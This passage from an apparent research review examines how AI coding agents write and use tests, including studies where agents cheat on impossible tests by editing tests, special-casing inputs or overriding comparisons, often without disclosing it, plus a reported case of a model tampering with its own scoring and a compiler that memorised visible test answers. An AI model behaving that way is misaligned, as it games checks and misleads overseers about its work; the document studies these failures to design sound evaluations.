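| Mean | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.7 |

(The paper's own summary gives slightly lower means for step-by-step reasoning, 13.4, and for the kept conversation, 11.7.)

The three middle columns cover common ways of prompting a model to think harder. The model summarised the code before testing it, reasoned step by step about the expected behaviour, or wrote tests and then answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them. None of these recovered the loss. Giving the model the description as well as the code hardly helped. Fault detection was only 1.9 points lower for tests written from the code alone than for tests written from both, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

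The last column gives results for leakage from an earlier step of the same session. The researchers put the faulty program into the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, then had the user ask for unit tests, as many people do with a coding assistant. The loss was about as large as when the prompt for the tests included the code. The conversation contained the whole program, so the experiment does not show how much would leak from only a plan or a passing remark.

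The tests written after the code were at least as numerous and thorough as those written from the description alone. With the self-check, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, and still detected fewer faults. In nearly all set-ups the tests ran more than 94% of the program's lines. Tests written from the description often did worst at choosing inputs on which the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs, yet they detected the most faults. This suggests that the difference lies in the expected values. A test author that has read the faulty median program may well choose the revealing input, [1, 2, 3, 4], but assert the program's wrong answer, 2. Konstantinou and colleagues favour this explanation but did not measure the correctness of the assertions directly.

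They also weakened the MBPP descriptions in three ways, for example by using vaguer words. Models that saw only a weakened description still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than models that saw the description and the code. Only the test author's input was weakened, so the experiment doesn't cover a vague request that misleads both the implementer and the test author.

Even the independent tests missed three quarters of the faults. In the earlier probability model, where 200 of 1,000 programs are wrong, raising detection from 14% to 25% would expose 22 more wrong programs. If the implementer is as likely to break a correct program as to repair a wrong one, this gain disappears if the independent tests reject an additional 2.75% of the 800 correct programs. The experiment used only faulty programs, so it did not measure how often the tests reject correct ones.

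### Faulty code from the model itself and from elsewhere

Three of AgentCoder's developers had measured the same effect in older models. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave eleven models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, 470 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS (a larger set of programming problems). They chose tasks for which at least one model had written a wrong program. They judged the correctness of tests as in the AgentCoder paper, and only correct tests could count as catching a fault. The figures below are averages over the three benchmarks.

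| What the model saw | Correct tests | Faulty programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% | 69.0% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Description and faulty code | 47.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Faulty code only | 47.0% | 42.1% |

On HumanEval alone, 80.4% of tests were correct when the prompt included correct code and 57.1% when it included faulty code. When GPT-4 wrote tests from a description and faulty code, 97.9% of the incorrect ones were wrong because of a wrong expected value.

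A test author normally does not know whether the program it is shown is correct. By these averages, seeing the program raises test accuracy by 1.5 points if the program is correct and lowers it by 25.3 points if it is wrong. Showing the code therefore improves accuracy only if fewer than about 6% of programs are wrong. The share of faulty programs caught fell much less than test accuracy, from 69.0% to 63.3%, because a suite needs only one correct test that triggers the fault.

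Huang and colleagues made the same comparison on real software, but most of the generated tests were wrong whichever version of the code the model had seen. On the 41 faults for which a model wrote at least some correct tests, suites written from the corrected code caught 13.5% and suites written from the faulty code caught 7.1%.

The researchers also tested whether a model's own code misleads it most. For each model, they measured how much test accuracy fell when they replaced correct code in the prompt with faulty code. Accuracy fell by an average of 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere and 8.5 points when the model had written it. This is the opposite of what one would expect if models found their own mistakes especially convincing.

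The results behind this average differ widely between models. A model's own code misled it less than code from elsewhere in 21 of the 33 combinations of model and benchmark, but in only 5 of 11 on HumanEval. GPT-4 lost 16.1 points there with its own faulty code and gained 6.6 with faulty code from elsewhere. On APPS, Llama 3 was 51.7 points more accurate with its own faulty code than with its own correct code, so some of the comparisons probably rest on very few tasks.

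If the result is real, it has at least two possible explanations, and the study does not distinguish between them. A model's own wrong programs may be closer to correct ones, and in the study GPT-4 wrote somewhat better tests as the faulty code became more similar to the correct code. Or a model that misreads a task may write wrong tests whether or not it sees its program, so seeing the program would do less harm. In that case, a fresh session on the same model would improve the tests little, and changing the model would help more.

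The finding weakens the idea that the implementer is the worst possible reader of its own code. But a model's own faulty code still lowered accuracy on average, so the finding does not support showing the code to the test author. The newer models in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment also lost 8 to 18 points of fault detection when the faulty program appeared as their own earlier answer. The finding matters most for systems that use a different model as the test author but let it read the implementer's code. That model may be misled more than the implementer's own model would be, so using a different model without hiding the code could make the tests worse.

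### What a test author misses without the code

Hiding the code from the test author does little harm when the task is a short function with a good description. In the 2024 study, models that saw only the description wrote almost as many correct tests as those that also saw correct code, and slightly more suites in which every test was correct (48.4% against 44.9%). In a real project, the test author also has to know which classes to call, how to prepare the database and which helper functions exist.

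Qi and colleagues measured how well agents handle this. Their benchmark contains 5,086 requirements from eight open-source projects in five programming languages, each paired with the developers' own test. The requirements are written in a structured form of English. A requirement for computing a median might read, "Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4, when the user asks for the median, then the result is 2.5." An agent receives the requirement, the signatures of the methods to call, and a copy of the project with placeholders instead of the code that implements the requirement. The copy also lacks the tests for all the other requirements.

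The researchers ran each finished test on the real program and then on mutants of it. They call a test complete if it passes on the real program and catches every mutant that the developers' test catches. Across 2,051 requirements, OpenAI's Codex running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a passing test for 82.8%, the highest rate of any configuration, and a complete one for 33.8%. The share of complete tests rises to 53.9% if a test needs to catch only 95% of the mutants that the developers' test catches. GPT-6 Sol cost about 30 times as much per test as GPT-6 Luna but wrote complete tests for only 31.3% of requirements, compared with Luna's 28.3%.

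Many of the tests that failed on the real program failed for reasons unrelated to the requirement. In a sample of failures from the best-passing configuration, 45% called classes or methods that did not exist or connected them wrongly. For example, 40 of GPT-6 Luna's tests for an online-shop project called the same nonexistent function. Another 25% broke rules that the code enforces but its signatures do not show. Hiding the project's remaining code as well lowered the best configuration's pass rate to 75.4% but left the share of complete tests at 33.7%. Reading the surrounding code thus helped the agent write tests that ran but made almost no difference to how much they checked.

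Most tests that passed but missed mutants did so because the requirement left something out. In a blockchain toolkit, 25 requirements named a few fields of a server's response, while the developers' tests compared the whole response. Only 9 of the agents' 320 passing tests for these requirements were complete. One of the researchers then reworded 17 of the requirements to state the full comparison, without naming any code, and GPT-6 Luna wrote complete tests for 14 of them, up from 2.

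These results overstate the harm of hiding the code. Qi and colleagues did not run the agents with the relevant code visible, so nobody knows how many additional complete tests they would have written. A test that checks only what the requirement states may also be valid, even if the developers chose to check more. The agents also could not run their tests against a working implementation. Allowing this would let the test author fix a wrong method name without seeing the code, but the test author might also change a correct expected value to match the program.

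Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, trace both missed faults and false rejections to the test author not knowing what should happen in unusual cases. It either leaves such a case untested or guesses, and a test based on a wrong guess rejects correct code. When they gave the test author an explicit list of rules for small functions, its tests falsely rejected no code on the main set of tasks. For a median function, one such rule would be that an even-length list returns the mean of its two middle values.

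Even a good list of rules omits cases that can be found only in the code. Shukla and colleagues looked for such cases with property-based testing, in which a tool checks a general rule on many generated inputs. They ran two agents, both using Claude Opus 5, on 25 applications that coding agents had built from written requirements. One agent wrote down the expected behaviour from the requirements before it opened the code, and could add to its list afterwards. The other saw only the code.

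Together the agents found 169 likely faults. Both found 70 of them, the agent that started from the requirements found another 56, and the agent that saw only the code found the other 43. Mishandled input made up 49% of the faults that only the code-only agent found, compared with 16% of those that only the requirements agent found. In an online shop, for example, the code-only agent noticed that some routes checked a quantity before using it and others crashed on a malformed one. The requirements agent found more faults in the product's logic. In a photo-sharing application, for example, it found that a follow request made while an account was private stayed pending after the account became public, although following a public account should take effect at once.

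A bug in a chat application shows why it matters where a test's expected value comes from. The application implemented one rule twice, and the copies disagreed on whether a member could remove someone of equal rank, which the requirements allowed. Both agents found the contradiction, but the one that had read only the code suggested changing the correct copy.

The comparison favours the first agent, because it had both the requirements and the code while the other had only the code. The study also has no definitive list of faults. Another instance of Claude Opus 5 judged the failing tests without knowing which agent had written them, and a manual check of 25 candidates supported its verdicts. In a more even comparison, one agent took its expected behaviour only from the requirements and the other only from the code. The requirements-only agent found fewer faults overall, but of different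 kinds. That is why Shukla and colleagues let their agent read the code after writing its first list. Sion and April are stricter, since they freeze the first tests.

### Writing the tests first within one agent

Writing the tests first keeps an agent from copying a program's faults into them, even without a separate session. But wrong tests can still lead to wrong code, because the agent repairs its program until it passes, even if a test expects the wrong result. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, the faulty programs came from sessions that had never seen the tests. Their 25% detection rate therefore applies to a test author in a separate session, and a single agent that writes its tests first may do worse.

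A separate session doesn't have to use many extra tokens. In the earlier example, the 500-token description is read twice. On a large project, the second session also has to explore the code base again.

*TDAD* (Test-Driven Agentic Development; Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) is the best-known warning against test-first instructions. It tested Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model compressed to run on consumer hardware, on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified. It compared the standard instructions with instructions to write tests first, and with a version that added a map showing which existing tests each source file could affect. It counted regressions, existing tests that passed before the agent's change and failed after it.

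| Instructions | Issues resolved | Changes submitted | Existing tests broken | Regression rate | Changes that broke at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31 | 86 | 562 of 9,245 | 6.08% | 26 |
| Write tests first | 31 | 75 | 799 of 8,040 | 9.94% | 25 |
| Write tests first, with the map | 29 | 74 | 155 of 8,536 | 1.82% | 25 |

The rise from 6.08% to 9.94% depends on a few issues. About the same number of changes broke something in all three conditions, but some broke every existing test that the benchmark checks for the issue. On one issue from the web framework Django, the agent broke 352 of 352 tests under the test-first instructions and 4 under the standard ones. Without that issue, the rates would be 5.8% for test-first and 6.3% for standard. On another issue, the agent broke all 322 tests under the standard instructions and 4 under the test-first ones. Alonso and colleagues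 ran no significance tests, and with so few issues determining the totals, the increase could easily be due to chance.

Alonso and colleagues suggest that the longer instructions took up space the small model needed for the project's code, since it could read only about 32,000 tokens at a time. They also suggest that the agent attempted larger changes. They expect that stronger models may not have the same problem. The experiment measured damage to old behaviour, while the tests an agent writes first usually check the new behaviour. Alonso and colleagues do not report whether those tests were correct, or how often the agent wrote them first as instructed, so the result provides little evidence about misreadings shared by tests and code.

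The map had a larger effect on the total, but it did not reduce the number of changes that broke something, and a few very damaging changes affect this comparison too. The map gave the agent the names of tests that the project's developers had already written, whose expected values did not depend on how the agent read the issue.

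## Experiments that hide or lock the tests

Code can mislead the agent that writes the tests, and the reverse also happens. An agent that can see the tests while it writes code works to pass them, which helps when the tests are right but does harm when they are wrong or when the agent finds a way to pass without doing the task. Researchers have measured both the benefit and the harm by hiding tests, locking them or planting wrong ones.

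### Tests that no honest program can pass

Agents' cheating is hard to count because a passing test looks the same whether the agent solved the task or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the task. Claude Sonnet 4 created them by altering the tests of two existing benchmarks in one of two ways. A one-off alteration changes the expected value in a single test. A conflicting alteration adds a copy of a test with a different expected value, so that the same call has to give two results. For example, if a task defines the median of an even-length list as the mean of its two middle values, the one-off version might expect `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` to be 3, and the conflicting version might expect both 2.5 and 3. An agent can pass either version only by departing from its instructions, so its pass rate is its cheating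 rate.

The researchers discarded altered tests that the developers' original fix or the unchanged program could pass. This left 349 issues from SWE-bench Verified in each version. They also altered 103 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, but had no standard solutions to check those changes against. The researchers instructed agents to put the task description above the tests, not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test looked wrong.

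The agents nevertheless cheated often on the software issues. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting versions and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. On the contest problems, which need only a single function, GPT-5 passed just 2.9% of the one-off versions.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating into four kinds. Agents edited the tests, made comparisons succeed regardless of the values, returned different results for the same call, or wrote special cases for the tested inputs. On the conflicting software issues, the Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four kinds more than 14% of the time.

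The researchers then compared three levels of access to the tests on the software issues:

| Access to the tests | Impossible tasks passed | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full (read and edit) | GPT-5 54%, Opus 4.1 50%, o3 49% (conflicting versions) | Baseline |
| Locked (read only) | Fewer, especially for Opus 4.1, but special-casing and altered comparisons remained | Close to the baseline |
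| Hidden | Almost none | Lower |

The result for hidden tests follows almost directly from the design, because an agent that cannot see that a test expects 3 has no reason to return 3, even if it would have cheated had it known. The experiment therefore shows that hiding tests removes the opportunity to cheat, but it doesn't show that hiding them makes an agent more honest. Zhong and colleagues think that most of the few remaining passes came from programs written to cope with unexpected tests.

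Locking the tests helps more with models that cheat mainly by editing them. Edits made up more than 79% of Opus 4.1's cheats, so locking could cut its cheating rate from 50% to about 10% if it did not switch to another method. At least 42% of GPT-5's cheats did not involve editing the tests, so under the same assumption it would still pass about 23% or more of the conflicting tasks. These estimates are rough because the researchers classified cheats from two agent set-ups together.

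Locking the tests could also make the finished program worse, because an agent that can't correct a bad test may special-case its input instead. Changing the impossible expected value of 3 back to 2.5 violates the agent's instructions but may leave a correct program, while special-casing the list [1, 2, 3, 4] leaves a wrong one. ImpossibleBench counts both as cheating, so its rates do not separate forbidden repairs of bad tests from damage to the program.

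### Newer models and one added sentence

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on the contest problems from ImpossibleBench, and the agents could read and edit the tests.

| Model | One-off tasks passed | All impossible tasks passed | 95% interval for all impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 39 of 180 (21.7%) | 16.3–28.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 5 of 180 (2.8%) | 1.2–6.3% |
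| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 2 of 120 (1.7%) | 0.5–5.9% |

No model passed a conflicting task. Sonnet cheated much more than the larger Opus and the smaller Haiku, so cheating did not simply rise or fall with a model's strength. Lack of ability does not explain Sonnet's cheating either, since it solved 29 of the 30 original tasks Ghosh gave it.

In every cheat, the agent special-cased its program to fit the wrong test, and no agent left an edited test behind. Locking the tests would probably not have prevented any of this cheating, although Ghosh did not try it. In 16 of the 55 cheats in this part of the study, the special-casing was already in the agent's first program, when it had read the wrong test but had not yet run any tests.

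Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly reduced cheating. On the same 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times under the standard instructions, 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read its transcript, and 6 times when told that a person would review its work. "This session is recorded" also reduced the number to 6, and "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" reduced it to 1. Ghosh later repeated the standard instructions and counted 24 cheats, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop. Sonnet solved 28 or 29 of the 30 original tasks under every wording, but with so few tasks, this result rules out only a large loss of performance.

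Instructions may work less well on realistic software. In ImpossibleBench, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1% on the conflicting contest problems, but only from 66% to 54% on the conflicting software issues. Ghosh tested the added sentences mainly on Sonnet, and only on single-function problems.

Sonnet and Opus did not mention any of their 52 cheats during the task. When Ghosh asked the models for a final report on what they had changed, why, and what the user should know, they disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. Such a report could show a separate test author which of its tests to check.

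### Visible and hidden scores on larger programs

Correct tests can also mislead if they cover too little of the task. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 programs, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features in ways the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test does both in the same query.

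Zhao and colleagues measure a version of Sion and April's evaluation gap that counts tests passed instead of whole programs. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had one.

The gap also grew with the size of the program. At the 90th percentile of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a rough guide to how far visible tests can be trusted.

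Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, which usually means exploiting a measure of success without doing what it is meant to measure. Deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features did not work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code could not use columns from a joined table.

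The clearest exploit was a compiler that had memorised the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of them and none of the hidden tests. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the program with the higher score on the visible tests, which was the one with the memorised answers.

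Because the hidden tests are harder, there would probably be some gap even if an agent had never seen the visible tests. The study does not compare agents that saw the visible tests with agents that did not, so it cannot show how much of the gap comes from visibility. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and changed little on several others. SpecBench therefore supports using hidden tests as a final check, but it does not show that hiding tests leads an agent to write better code.

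### Why hiding tests costs performance

Tests help to specify a program as well as check it. An implementer that can read `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` learns which kind of median the user wants, what to call the function and what form its input takes. Hiding the test removes this information unless the task description contains it.

Cuadron and Gupta measured the value of such information in real projects. Each trial started from a project in which either the agent or the original developers had correctly completed all the earlier requests, and the agent then received the next one. The repository contained the developers' tests for the earlier requests in one set of runs but not in the other. The tests for the new request stayed hidden in both.

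In this comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 gained the 4 to 5 points mentioned earlier. They had failed about 5 to 7% of requests with the earlier tests hidden, so the gain removed most of the failures. Technical problems made the scores of two other models unsuitable for this comparison.

The gain was about the same whether the agent built on its own code or on the developers' code, so it did not close the gap between the two. That gap was already small with the tests hidden. Fable 5 scored 2.3 points lower on its own code than on the developers', and GPT-5.6 scored 0.4 points higher. Chance could explain either difference.

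Cuadron and Gupta attribute the gain to two kinds of information in the visible tests. Agents could see when they had broken existing behaviour, and they could learn the names, function signatures and conventions that the hidden tests for the next request relied on. These were accurate tests written by the project's developers, so the result is weak evidence about showing an implementer tests that another agent has written.

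In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models the same task descriptions with up to three example inputs. The prompts included either the correct outputs, wrong outputs of the same type, or no outputs. The models wrote one program per prompt and could not run anything. The table shows the percentage of 378 MBPP+ tasks (MBPP with more hidden tests) that each model solved, judged on inputs that were not in the prompts.

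| Model | Description only | Example inputs only | Correct examples | Wrong examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.4 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 66.3 | 69.0 | 73.7 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.2 | 68.6 | 76.1 | 61.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 72.2 | 76.2 | 79.7 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 70.9 | 74.5 | 79.5 | 47.4 |

Correct outputs added 3.5 to 7.5 points over inputs alone. The benefit was less consistent on other benchmarks, and no model clearly gained on contest problems.

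Wrong outputs hurt the two largest models more than the smaller ones. Compared with the description alone, Qwen3.8 gained 8.6 points from correct examples and lost 23.5 from wrong ones. Showing it examples would therefore help on average only if fewer than about 27% of tasks came with wrong ones. This comparison may exaggerate the danger, because the researchers changed nearly every output in the wrong set, while a real test suite may have one bad test among many. It may also understate the danger, because the models were not working in a loop, where a wrong test would keep failing until the agent changed something.

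In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues measured how well tests convey a requirement that the description leaves open. They wrote 20 kinds of ambiguous task, each with two valid interpretations. One was a median function that could return either the lower or the upper middle value of an even-length list. They kept the description and three example inputs the same and changed only the outputs to match one interpretation or the other. They then tested each program on new inputs.

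Qwen3.8 followed the second interpretation in 14.7% of cases without examples, 70.3% with matching examples, and 100% when the researchers stated the rule in words. It followed both versions of the examples for the same task 65.8% of the time, while the two weakest models did so 11.1% of the time. Tests therefore convey requirements, but a sentence in the description works better for these models. A project that hides its tests can recover much of what they contained by adding the missing rules to the description.

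Tests that catch more faults are not necessarily more useful as examples. Liang and colleagues gave the models one of two sets of three tests, which caught either 92.3% or 62.0% of a collection of faulty programs. Using the stronger set changed the share of tasks solved by between −0.6 and +1.1 points, although a gain of up to 5 points can't be ruled out. A project could therefore show the implementer a few simple examples and keep its stricter tests hidden without losing much.

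### The case against locking

Locking protects wrong tests too. In ImpossibleBench, each one-off task combines a sound description with one wrong test. GPT-5 was told to stop and report such a test, but in 76% of the software tasks it found a way to pass instead. If a separate test author makes a mistake, the implementer may well change correct code to fit it. Han and colleagues gave this explanation for much of TDFlow's poor performance with generated tests, which TDFlow had locked.

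Locked tests that contradict each other can also trap an implementer in a loop. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, built a system in which one coding agent turns a written specification into tests and another revises a prompt until the tests pass. The prompt contains the instructions for a third agent, which might handle customer service or approve expenses. (Alonso and colleagues' unrelated paper uses the same abbreviation.)

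Five of Rehan's 12 attempts to build an updated version of such an agent failed. In two, the test author had written conflicting tests, and in the other three, the implementer used up its allowed rounds. Most of the failed runs passed all but one or two visible tests. Often, making one test pass caused another to fail, which Rehan attributes to ambiguous wording in the specification. He suggests sending such conflicts to a fresh test author that sees only the specification and a summary of the failure, but did not try this.

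Giving the implementer a way to stop can reduce the harm from wrong tests. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a person, GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting software issues fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 improved much less. Performance on the original tasks dropped only slightly. These agents could still edit the tests, but the same option could be added to a system that locks them.

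TDD-Agent lets a single agent revise both its tests and its code. Whether this works better than locking the tests depends on how well the agent can tell which of the two is wrong. Suppose 100 test runs fail, 60 because the code is wrong and 40 because the test is. If the tests are locked and the implementer always changes the code, it makes the wrong repair 40 times. An agent that can change either one makes 20 wrong repairs if it picks the right one 80% of the time, and 50 if it guesses at random.

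More generally, if w is the share of failures that wrong tests cause, and a is how often the agent correctly identifies what is wrong, revising both beats locking when

a > 1 − w

Locking suits tests that are nearly always right, such as those written by a project's developers. If only 10% of failures come from wrong tests, an agent without a lock would do better only if it could tell more than 90% of the time whether the test or the code was wrong. Letting the agent revise both makes more sense when the tests are less reliable. At the error rates of GLM-5.2's test suites in Cuadron and Gupta's trial, about 73% of rejected programs would be correct, so the agent would need to be right only about 27% of the time. These thresholds assume that wrongly changing a test does as much harm as wrongly changing the code.

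The evidence suggests that agents make this judgement poorly. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review pairs of programs for the same request, one correct and one wrong, with each program reviewed separately. The best reviewer accepted the correct program and rejected the wrong one in 18.8% of pairs. Three GPT models accepted 68 to 82% of their own wrong programs, compared with 37 to 52% of wrong programs by other models. The reviewers did not start from a failing test, which might have pointed them to the fault, but an agent that revises its own code and tests has the same reason to favour its own work.

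TDD-Agent could solve more tasks and still weaken correct tests, which could let faults through later. To judge whether its approach is safe, an evaluation would have to count both the tests it corrects and the tests it weakens, for example by checking each revised test against a trusted program. ImpossibleBench cannot measure how many correct tests agents weaken, because the tests its agents edited were wrong to begin with.

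### Reporting a failure without showing the test

An implementer can learn from a hidden test without reading it. Sion and April's verifier, for example, returns a counterexample instead of its test code. After an agent's work failed the hidden tests, Cuadron and Gupta told it only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code.

On average, this raised the share of 20-request chains that agents completed from 51% to 59%. It also raised by 3 to 9 percentage points the share of chains in which an agent broke a previously passing test. For GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, naming the failing tests once worked about as well as repeating the bare message three times.

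The researchers also randomly told GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra that correct work had failed. In about 98% of these cases, the code still passed after the unnecessary repair. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered chain completion by at most 2 points, but rejecting half of them cancelled most of the benefit of the messages.

For a separate test author, the earlier limit of 3.75% for wrongly rejected programs assumed that an implementer was as likely to break a correct program as to repair a wrong one. In the false-alarm trial, the chance of breaking a correct program (b) was about 2%. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of real failures (g) after one message. These values raise the limit to about 56%.

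A wrong test that the implementer can see would probably do more damage than a bare message, because it specifies a wrong answer and keeps failing until the code produces it. The 2% estimate may also be too low for hidden tests in practice, because false alarms in the trial were random, while wrong tests probably cluster on ambiguous tasks, where an implementer is less sure of its own answer.

### Keeping hidden tests out of reach

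Zhong and colleagues cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that o3 tampered with the scoring of its own work. Withholding tests therefore protects them only if the agent cannot reach the grader.

Rehan's system does this with containers, which are isolated environments with their own files:

1. One agent writes the visible and hidden tests from the specification.
2. The implementer works in a container that holds only the visible tests. The hidden ones are on a separate storage volume that this container never connects to.
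3. The visible tests are read-only, and the implementer can write only to the folder for its own output.
4. When the implementer has finished, a separate container runs the hidden tests.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 fills all the roles, in separate sessions with access to different files. Among the successful runs, which had passed every visible test, the first versions of the agents passed 97% of the hidden tests on average and the updated versions passed 78%. Rehan did not remove the measures one at a time, so these figures do not show how much hiding or locking the tests contributed. One agent wrote both the visible and hidden tests, so if it misread the specification, both sets would probably contain the same mistake.

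A grader can leak tests even when the agent isn't looking for them. In Cuadron and Gupta's first set of runs, the grader added the hidden tests to the agent's container and saved the result, which left them in the repository for the next request. Agents in the visible-test condition saw the tests this way. In the second set, the researchers saved the agent's work before any hidden test entered the container and graded a disposable copy. Ghosh's system copies the work out after the agent's container has stopped and runs the hidden tests in new containers. The agent's container also has no network connection, so the agent can't reach the grader over the network.

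## Trials of a tester with a fresh context and a tester from another provider

Hiding or locking tests protects them from the implementer but does not make them correct, so it matters a great deal which agent writes them. Two trials in 2026 compared a tester on the same model as its partner with a tester from another provider, with opposite results. In Sion and April's trial, a fresh session on the implementer's own model wrote better tests than the other provider's model. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, found the other provider's model better at strengthening an existing test suite.

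### Five sets of tests for the same program

Sion and April used three small services, each a Python class that answers requests much as a web service would. One stores documents and takes payments, one books rooms, and one lends equipment. Every service has a specification with ten requirements, a few visible tests of ordinary cases, a larger hidden suite, and a reference program that passes both. Sion and April wrote the documents service. Mistral Medium 3.5 and Qwen 3.7-Plus, which had no other part in the comparison, wrote the other two, so that the result would not rest only on faults the researchers had designed.

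The services came with 46 planted faults. Each is a single small edit to the reference program that the visible tests miss and the hidden tests catch. One fault in the documents service concerns idempotency keys, which are labels that a client attaches to a payment so that a retry doesn't charge the user twice. The specification ties each key to the user, but the faulty version ties it to the login session. A user who logs in again and retries a payment could then be charged twice.

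In each run, Claude Sonnet 5.5 first acted as the implementer. It read the specification and the visible tests, wrote a program and its own tests, and revised them for up to five rounds. The trial then compared five sets of tests for that program:

1. The implementer's own tests.
2. Tests that a fresh Sonnet 5.5 session wrote from the specification and the name of the class, without seeing the program.
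3. Tests that a fresh Sonnet 5.5 session wrote after reading the specification and the program. This verifier then received up to six mutants of the program that its tests had missed, and could add tests to catch them.
4. Tests from a fresh Sonnet 5.5 session that worked in both phases. It wrote and froze tests from the specification, then read the program, received surviving mutants and added more tests.
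5. Tests from GPT-5.5, which followed the same two phases.

When a verifier's test failed on the program, the implementer received a counterexample and had up to three rounds to repair the program or dispute the complaint.

Sion and April ran every service five times, for a total of 15 runs. Before starting, they registered two hypotheses. They expected the Sonnet 5.5 verifier that worked in both phases to catch more faults than the implementer's tests and to perform differently from the GPT-5.5 verifier, without predicting which verifier would do better. A test counted as catching a fault only if it also passed on the reference program, so a suite could not score well by rejecting everything.

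| Tests written by | Documents (14 faults) | Booking (17) | Loans (15) | Mean | Caught after a scoring fix (of 230) | Extra tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementer | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 196 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5.5, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 216 | 67,400 |
| Sonnet 5.5, program and mutants | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 219 | 76,400 |
| Sonnet 5.5, both phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 221 | 125,900 |
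| GPT-5.5, both phases | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 200 | 69,800 |

The 230 cases are the 46 faults in each of five runs. The scoring fix corrects an error in the software that ran the tests.

To compare two sets of tests, Sion and April counted each fault in favour of the set that caught it in more of the five runs. Eleven faults favoured the Sonnet 5.5 verifier that worked in both phases, one favoured the implementer, and 34 were tied (p = 0.006). Seven of the eleven came from the booking service and four from the documents service. On the loans service, the implementer and all the Sonnet 5.5 verifiers caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run, which left almost no room for them to differ.

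The faults that separated them each involved a subtle interaction that the implementer had handled correctly in its program but had not tested. Its tests never caught the fault with idempotency keys or a similar one with the bookmarks that mark where the next page of results begins. The verifier caught these two faults in 6 of 10 cases.

### Where the fresh verifier's lead came from

Most of the gain came from tests that the verifier wrote before it saw any code. In the runs with both phases, those tests caught 213 of the 230 cases, and the tests it wrote later caught only 7 more. The implementer's tests caught 196.

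The implementer's program passed every hidden test in all 15 runs, so this lead does not show that a fresh session avoids the implementer's misreadings. The trial instead measured how well each suite would expose faults introduced later. In the earlier probability model, the result is evidence about d, the chance that tests catch an error they do not share, but not about r, the chance that the test author repeats a misreading. A pilot on 20 short programming tasks had the same problem. The implementer solved 19, and failed the other because the hidden tests required behaviour that the task description had left open.

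The verifiers also used more compute than the implementer alone. The two-phase Sonnet 5.5 verifier used a median of 125,900 extra tokens per run, and Sion and April had no condition in which the implementer spent that many more tokens on its own tests. The implementer also received no surviving mutants. The mutants explain little of the gain, since the tests written after the verifier had read the program added only 7 of the 24 extra cases. But the implementer might have caught many of the other 17 if told to spend another 67,000 tokens going through the specification line by line.

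Hiding the program from the verifier made little difference here. The verifier that read the program from the start caught slightly more faults than the one that never saw it, although it also received the mutants. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, reading the code cut fault detection from about 25% to 14%, but the programs in that experiment were faulty. The programs here were correct, so copying an expected value from the code did no harm. An agent can learn from correct code when testing it, but it cannot know in advance that the code is correct.

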